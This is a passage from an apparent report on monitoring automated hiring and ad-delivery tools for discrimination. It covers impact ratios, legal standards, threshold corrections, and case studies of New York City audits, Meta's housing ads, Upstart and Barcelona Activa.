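| All applicants | 100 of 500 (20%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

The tool marks down long breaks from work, and three times as many women as men have one. Men and women with similar work histories pass at the same rate, but this shows that the tool is fair only if the employer can justify treating people with and without breaks differently. The employer should also confirm that the breaks cause the disparity by resubmitting some rejected résumés with the break filled in.

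### Is the penalty job-related, and is there an alternative?

The tool rejects almost everyone with a long break, so the employer can't learn from the tool's records how such people would perform. It may have evidence from before it bought the tool. Suppose it had hired 60 people with long breaks, and 51 of them (85%) completed probation, the same share as among other hires. The sample is small and was chosen by recruiters, but it doesn't support the penalty. If the concern behind the penalty is out-of-date skills, the employer can ask for a current licence or set a short skills test.

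Under the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion, the employer could keep the penalty on much weaker grounds, because a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts don't have to follow that opinion, so an employer that relies on it is taking a risk.

Even a justified practice can be unlawful if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that one almost always exists, because many different models can solve the same prediction problem equally well. Suppose the developer removes the penalty and adjusts the single cut-off so that the same number of people pass. It tests both versions on 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose later performance it knows:

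| | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 200 | 185 |
| Women who pass | 160 | 175 |
| Qualified people among those who pass | 270 of 360 | 270 of 360 |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The new version is just as good at finding qualified people. It would meet even the strictest legal test described in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which requires the alternative to perform equally well on the measure the developer trained the model to optimise. Cost can still rule it out. The Office of Legal Counsel considers cost and other burdens when deciding whether an alternative is equally effective, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the test as requiring an alternative the employer could find without undue hardship.

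A developer that tries many versions and picks the one with the smallest measured gap can be misled by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone moves the measured gap by about 1.7 percentage points either way. If 100 versions all had a true gap of 4 points and their measurement errors were independent, the best-looking one would typically appear to have no gap. The errors of similar models overlap, so the effect is usually smaller, but the developer should still retest its chosen version on new résumés.

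The law leaves rejected applicants to find a less discriminatory alternative and prove that it exists, though they have neither the model nor the test data. *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (King and Wang, 2024) concludes that this burden of proof has not led employers to adopt alternatives.

### Correcting, restricting or suspending the tool

The developer has to remove the penalty, which may take weeks. In the meantime, the employer can restrict the tool by sending every résumé with a long break to a recruiter, whatever the applicant's sex. In June that would have been 200 résumés out of 1,000. Restricting the tool is better than suspending it if the employer knows the cause of the disparity and recruiters can handle the extra work. Otherwise, suspension is safer.

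The employer can also lower the cut-off for everyone. In the bell-curve example, passing half the men instead of a fifth raises the ratio from 0.80 to 0.88. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and recruiters would have to read 940 of every 2,000 résumés instead of about 360.

### Separate cut-offs: evidence from eight evaluations

A developer can close a gap without finding its cause by giving each group its own cut-off. This is a form of post-processing, meaning that it changes the decisions and leaves the model alone. Narla tested it in 2026 with ThresholdOptimizer, a free tool that chooses the cut-offs automatically. The eight evaluations used seven datasets, because two of them drew on the same law-school records. Narla trained two or three types of model for each, which gave 21 comparisons. These are the results for one type, gradient boosting:

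| Evaluation | Groups compared | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| US census, income | Race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Law school | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Law school, second version | Race | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| Health-care use | Race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| School grades | Sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| LendingClub, default | Income band | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm loans, default | Type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

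The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions. Across all the models, the correction narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that began above 20 points. Counting the law-school data only once makes that 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. The five failures seem to come from how Narla measured or fitted the correction. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people removes four of them. In the census data, for example, the gap then falls from 30.2 to 7.8 points instead of rising. The fifth disappears when the cut-offs come from records the model wasn't trained on.

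The evidence of harm is weaker. The correction widened three of the four gaps that began below 5 points, but one of those three grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the other two came from the farm loans, where the groups were types of business rather than people.

A correction can make rates almost equal between groups while greatly changing them for everyone. Before the correction, the LendingClub model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% defaulted. Part of the increase may come from another change in the test, since the tool also set its cut-offs to meet a different accuracy goal. The loss of accuracy also varied widely. In the second law-school evaluation, one model lost 15.9 percentage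 points of accuracy and another lost 1.0 for nearly identical reductions in the gap.

ThresholdOptimizer also makes some decisions partly at random. Narla got different results from identical runs until the random seed was fixed. A rejected applicant might reasonably object to a partly random decision, even if the group totals are equal.

### Why separate cut-offs may be unlawful

In the bell-curve example, the employer could equalise pass rates by setting the women's cut-off 0.15 standard deviations below the men's. This would probably be illegal in the United States, because Title VII forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) quotes this rule and cites a 2006 case in which a federal appeals court applied it against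 the city of Shreveport, which had separated civil-service exam scores by race and sex. Even if a résumé score isn't a "test", the employer would still be treating applicants differently because of their sex.

Dropping the penalty for breaks treats everyone alike, but there is now a dispute over whether such a change can be discriminatory. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues instead that an organisation that removes an unnecessary barrier isn't preferring one group over another. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders also object that the Office relies on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

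Both sides draw on the New Haven firefighters' case. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because the city had thrown out exam results without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. An employer can reduce the risk of a similar ruling by changing the tool for future applicants and recording why. "Long breaks did not predict performance among our past hires" is a much safer reason than "we needed a ratio of 0.90".

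### People already affected, and what each side should report

Without the penalty, about 44 of June's 200 applicants with long breaks would have passed instead of 4. The 40 rejected because of the penalty are roughly 30 women and 10 men, but the employer can't tell which applicants they are. It should have recruiters reread all 196 rejected résumés and invite suitable people to interview or apply again. Rereading only the women's résumés would be disparate treatment. The employer should then do the same for earlier months.

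The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review is a good standard for this work. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. For lenders, *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists possible remedies, including offering credit to people wrongly refused and compensating them for their costs.

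| Step | What the deployer can do alone | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data | Compare exports with its own records | Confirm that the exports are complete |
| Find the stage | Recalculate by cut-off, applicant background and override | Run an old version on new résumés |
| Judge job-relatedness | Compare the criterion with the job and past hires | Supply evidence that the criterion predicts performance |
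| Find an alternative | Try another cut-off, a skills test or another product | Build and test a version without the criterion |
| Correct | Change the cut-off, send some cases to staff, suspend | Change the model |
| Review past cases | Reread applications and contact people | Say which versions and dates were affected |

The employer should send the developer the system version, the cut-off, the dates, and the number of applicants and passes in each group, counted separately for people with and without long breaks. The developer doesn't need names. The developer should reply with the cause, whether other customers have the same problem, a date for the correction, and new results by group. These reports are separate from any that the law requires them to send to regulators.

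From January 2027, Colorado's 2026 Act requires a developer to notify every deployer when it changes the tool's stated limitations or the measures that reduce its risks. If the developer confirms the employer's report of an effect on women and adds that effect to the known limitations, the tool's other customers should hear about it too.

### The incentive not to look

Monitoring can create evidence against the organisation that does it. A rejected applicant who sues needs figures like the employer's 20% and 16%. If the employer keeps the tool unchanged, its records show that it knew about the disparity. If it changes the tool, a rejected man may claim that it did so to favour women. King and Wang say that fear of such claims has made even well-meaning employers reluctant to adopt alternatives. An employer that never calculates the ratio seems to avoid all these problems.

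This incentive gets stronger as the law depends more on intent. The Office of Legal Counsel would infer likely intent when an employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative, but an employer that never looked for an alternative would not have refused one.

In 1996 Congress made the results of lenders' voluntary self-tests privileged under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so regulators and applicants generally can't use them to prove a violation of that Act. The Federal Reserve Board noted a parallel privilege under the Fair Housing Act. If a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action.

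But the privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in fictitious applicants. CFPB states that it does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally monitor approval rates. The lender also loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence, and has none in a case brought only under state law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the federal credit rule stopped recognising disparate impact on 21 July 2026. The Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognise it, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The protection is therefore weakest for state disparate-impact claims, which are among those that monitoring is most likely to reveal. Title VII has no equivalent privilege for employers.

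Employers can try to protect bias-testing data under the ordinary privilege for legal advice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that the hiring-software supplier didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. The district judge left the ruling in place in June.

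This protection suits an occasional legal review better than routine monitoring. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* warns that routine compliance testing probably won't qualify, and that a company that relies on good results in court may have to disclose the data behind them. Workday also restricted its results to people who needed them for legal advice. An employer that restricted its monthly ratios in this way would be hiding them from the recruiters and engineers who could correct the problem. The privilege also doesn't cover the raw applicant records, so an opponent's expert can use them to calculate the same ratios.

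The judge did order Workday to produce its federal reports on its own workforce, finding them relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. NPR reports that the EEOC voted on 8 December to stop collecting employers' demographic data, so later plaintiffs may have less of this evidence.

Ignorance is also a poor defence to a disparate-impact claim, because under the courts' traditional approach the applicant doesn't have to prove the employer's knowledge or intent. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from that failure. The EEOC has voted to rescind the federal guidelines that supported this inference, so it may carry less weight in future. The vote doesn't affect state rules such as California's, which make a lack of testing relevant to a claim.

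An employer that doesn't monitor for disparities therefore lowers its chance of being caught more than it lowers its liability. In the example, about 40 people a month would continue to lose a chance at an interview because of the penalty, and each of them could bring a claim. When the Workday plaintiffs subpoenaed third parties for applicant data, some replied that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. But the judge found no proof that Workday controlled its customers' data, so plaintiffs in such cases will probably have to get it from the employers. An employer that has never calculated its impact ratio could first learn it from the plaintiffs' expert report.

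## Has monitoring worked where it has been tried?

Monitoring has detected disparities in several places, but in only one of the cases below did a test show that an intervention under outside supervision reduced a disparity. After a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements, and their audiences moved closer to the expected mix of groups. New York City's annual audits have recorded some low impact ratios, but few employers publish an audit. A monitor found a disparity at the lender Upstart, but the monitor and the company could not agree on a remedy. In Barcelona, an audit found gaps in hiring decisions made years earlier.

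### New York City's annual audits

Few employers have published the bias audits that New York City's law has required since July 2023. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, found audit reports from 5% of the 391 employers it checked.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't check that decision. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

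In the reports that Wright and colleagues did find, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.80. This figure may be too favourable, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with only a small share of all ratios being low, because each audit reports many. If 4% of all ratios are low and an audit reports 20 independent ones, it has a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio. Every low ratio came from a comparison by race, either alone or combined with sex.

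Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

lowest selection rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + people with missing data)

highest selection rate = (known members selected + people with missing data) ÷ (known members + people with missing data).

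Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the employer doesn't know the sex of another 500 applicants. If all 500 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 180 ÷ 1,500 = 12% and the ratio would be 0.60; if the tool had passed them all, the ratio would be 2.27. By this method, which deliberately makes an extreme assumption about the missing people, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing people were distributed across groups like everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

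Some audits contained no information about real applicants. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and in some of these they generated scores at random or used data in which every group had the same selection rate. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools made by HireVue, and some of their figures were identical, probably because they came from the same pooled analysis.

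#### Why an annual ratio is not monitoring

Monitoring requires comparing successive results for the same tool, which New York's audits rarely allow. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, so they contained no new evidence. The reports also lacked version numbers, so a reader couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because of new applicants or a new model. Some employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier result.

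The law doesn't require an employer to respond to a low ratio either. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 two years in a row without investigating and still meet the audit requirement.

#### Enforcement

The city's enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller examined the work of the responsible city department from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

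The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The department can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the comptroller's findings as a sign of where regulation of hiring tools is heading.

New York's law has revealed some disparities, but no one has shown that it reduced any. For most employers, there is no public evidence that an audit took place.

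### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discriminating in housing advertising. Advertisers choose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then decide who in that audience sees the advertisement. The department alleged that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics that housing law protects, according to its case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid the maximum legal penalty, $115,054, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to reduce disparities in who sees housing advertisements.

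The settlement compares the eligible audience with the actual one. The eligible audience consists of people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta, with more weight for those who saw more. The actual audience consists of the people who were shown this advertisement. The difference, which the settlement calls variance, is

½ × the sum, over all groups, of the gap between the group's eligible share and its actual share.

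If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and men receive 40% of the displays, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 10% of the displays from women to men. Meta uses the sex people state in their profiles and estimates race with BISG, the proxy based on surname and address.

#### Targets and results

The two sides agreed on how many advertisements must have a variance of no more than 10%, and how many no more than 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. These figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), and cover advertisements with more than 1,000 displays:

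| Measure | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse also verified compliance in the three periods in between. But the targets allowed many exceptions. In mid-2024, 31% of these advertisements still had a racial variance above 5%.

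The rise from 2023 to 2024 may not be entirely due to improvement, because Meta changed which advertisements it counted. In 2023, it counted only those that started and finished within the four months. From 2024, it counted all those that finished in the period, whenever they started.

#### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms the arithmetic, but Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it couldn't check whether Meta had counted the displays correctly.

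In a 2023 test of Meta's method on invented users, Guidehouse found that the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy made variance look larger on average. The noise reduced the share of invented advertisements with a variance of 5% or less from 54.2% to 32.9%, so it was more likely to make Meta miss a target than to help it pass. In 2024, Guidehouse recalculated the real results as if every advertisement with inadequate samples or inconsistent counts had failed, and Meta still met all its targets.

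Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reviewer ran no test advertisements and received no information on costs.

#### What an independent test found

Imana and colleagues ran real advertisements in identical pairs, one with the Variance Reduction System and one without. The system reduced variance, but the advertisements that used it reached fewer people, and advertisers paid more for each person reached.

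The system works by changing bids. Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction, and the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score.

Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of $4, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.10. Its total value is the bid times the chance of a response, plus the quality score, or 0.30, so it loses to a rival at 0.32. If the advertisement has reached too few women and the person who would see it is likely to be a woman, the system might raise the bid to $4.80. The total value becomes 0.34, and the advertisement wins. The advertiser pays for the higher bids. If the average cost of reaching a person rises from 10 to 12 cents, a $1,000 budget reaches about 8,300 people instead of 10,000.

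Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less, so fairness did not require the extra cost.

They also criticise the settlement's measure, which Meta could satisfy without helping anyone:

- **Levelling down.** If 600 men and 400 women see an advertisement, Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it to 200 fewer men. No additional woman would see it. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) makes the same objection.
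- **Repeated displays.** The measure counts displays rather than people, so Meta could also balance the figures by showing the advertisement several times to the same women.
- **Small advertisements.** Each advertisement counts equally. Suppose 90 advertisements have 2,000 displays each and 10 have a million each. If Meta corrected only the 90 small ones, it would meet the 81% target for race while correcting less than 2% of the displays.

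These are weaknesses in the terms, and the last two do not show that Meta exploited them. The lower reach in the paired test is more worrying, because a balanced percentage does not help people who never see the housing advertisement.

Journalists and researchers had detected skewed delivery before the settlement, so the reviewer's task was to check the correction. The case is good evidence that a company can reduce a disparity when it faces a numerical target and outside checks, but much weaker evidence that more people from the disadvantaged groups learned about housing.

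Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system, and has since applied it to advertisements for jobs and credit. The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest covering advertisements up to August 2024.

### Upstart's lending model

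Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks decide on personal loans, agreed to outside monitoring in December 2020. It made the agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax served as monitor and published its fourth and final report in March 2024.

The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than White applicants. It then looked for other versions of the model that would narrow the gap. The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much predictive accuracy such a version could lose and still be a realistic alternative, and they had not reached agreement when the monitoring ended.

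Suppose that, given one borrower who repays and one who defaults, a lender's model ranks the one who repays higher 70.0% of the time, and an alternative model with a smaller racial gap does so 69.8% of the time. If the margin of error is half a percentage point, the difference could easily be chance, and a monitor could reasonably call the models equivalent. The lender could answer that 69.8% is still the best estimate, and that a small loss of accuracy is expensive across thousands of loans. More testing would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't show how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap.

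The Upstart case shows that an outside monitor with access to a company's model can detect a disparity and look for alternatives. But the monitoring didn't lead to an agreed reduction in the disparity. A monitoring agreement should therefore set the acceptable loss of accuracy before anyone sees the results.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers with the help of TalentClue, a recruitment platform from an outside supplier. *Applied and Filtered* examines about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The audit follows seven stages:

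1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and writes a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

#### Equal totals, unequal parts

The overall result looked fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the agency didn't systematically collect employers' decisions, so the hiring figures are probably incomplete.

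The gaps appeared when the auditor looked at who reached the shortlist for different kinds of job:

| Vacancies | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |

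Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work but worse for full-time and better-paid work. The agency matched women to vacancies with minimum pay that was on average €1,147 a year lower than those it matched men to. This gap persisted within 15 of the 20 sectors, so sector differences don't fully explain it. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, women's shortlisting rate was 0.77 times men's.

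These differences don't prove discrimination, because the data didn't include candidates' skills or experience. Education may explain part of the gap. The agency shortlisted people with degrees about 40% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women held most of the degrees, so a preference for less educated candidates would disadvantage them even if analysts ignored sex.

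The evidence on smaller groups is weaker. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of 285 non-binary candidates, against 11.9% of men, and sent none of them to employers. The shortlisting gap is too large to plausibly be chance. The lack of referrals is much weaker evidence of a disparity, because the agency referred only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates. At that rate, a group of 285 would have no referrals about 23% of the time.

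The audit also reports that the agency sent 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, but gives the size of that group as 242. Since 0.077% of 242 is less than one person, at least one of these figures must be wrong. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded these people, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

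#### What the agency could not learn about TalentClue

The supplier didn't tell the agency or the auditor how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates, how much weight it gives each factor, or whether the supplier had tested it for fairness. The agency also had no record of the people TalentClue left out of its search results, so nobody could calculate the platform's own selection rates.

The audit nevertheless presents the equal hiring totals as what a test of the model alone would have found. This is misleading, because analysts and employers affected those totals as well as the platform. The audit does show that an overall figure can hide gaps within a process, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm or people introduced them.

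Some of the missing information was under the agency's control, and a more open supplier would not have filled these gaps. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency didn't record when they did so. It also kept no record of search keywords or reasons for rejection, and it had no data on the sex of 24% of candidates.

#### A gap that narrowed without monitoring

The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would shrink the difference. But if the pool had equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so women's shortlisting rate also rose relative to men's.

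This can't be attributed to monitoring, because the agency had no system to detect such gaps and the auditor found no record of a deliberate correction. The audit found disparities too late to help the candidates affected. If the agency had tracked shortlisting by sex from the start, it could have seen the 2017 gap while those vacancies were still open. The paper recommends continuous evaluation for this reason, though its author works for Eticas, which audits AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

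### The barriers practitioners report

Many organisations that want to monitor their systems don't know how to do it well. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies at the American standards agency's three workshops in 2025. Two researchers sorted the comments by theme, so the results show which problems people raised but not how common each problem is or how much harm it causes.

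The cases in New York, Barcelona and elsewhere provide measurements or direct observations of some of the same barriers:

| Barrier that practitioners named | Evidence from a particular case |
|---|---|
| Organisations share too little information about data, models and incidents | In New York, 62% of audits did not identify the job for which the employer used the tool |
| Monitors lack trusted methods and tools | Meta's privacy noise changed one test result by 21 percentage points |
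| Monitoring takes staff and money | InfoJobs needed about five months of a data scientist's time to build its dashboard |
| It is hard to record how people and AI systems influence each other | Barcelona Activa did not record its analysts' search terms or reasons |
| Organisational incentives and culture can discourage monitoring | Only 5% of the employers checked in New York had published an audit, though the reasons are unknown |

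Each measurement comes from one place, so it can't show how widespread the barrier is. Rao and colleagues were also thinking mainly of advanced generative AI. Some of the problems they list, such as detecting deceptive behaviour by a model, matter less for a tool that only passes or rejects résumés. Others, such as detecting drift, apply to both kinds of system.

Practitioners also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor and how much to automate. They repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including field studies of systems in use. The paired advertisements in the Meta study are a good model, because they isolated the effect of a correction on a live system without access to the company's data. An employer could do something similar by randomly assigning applications to the old or the corrected version of its résumé tool for a month, then comparing the impact ratio and the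 number of women who reach an interview.
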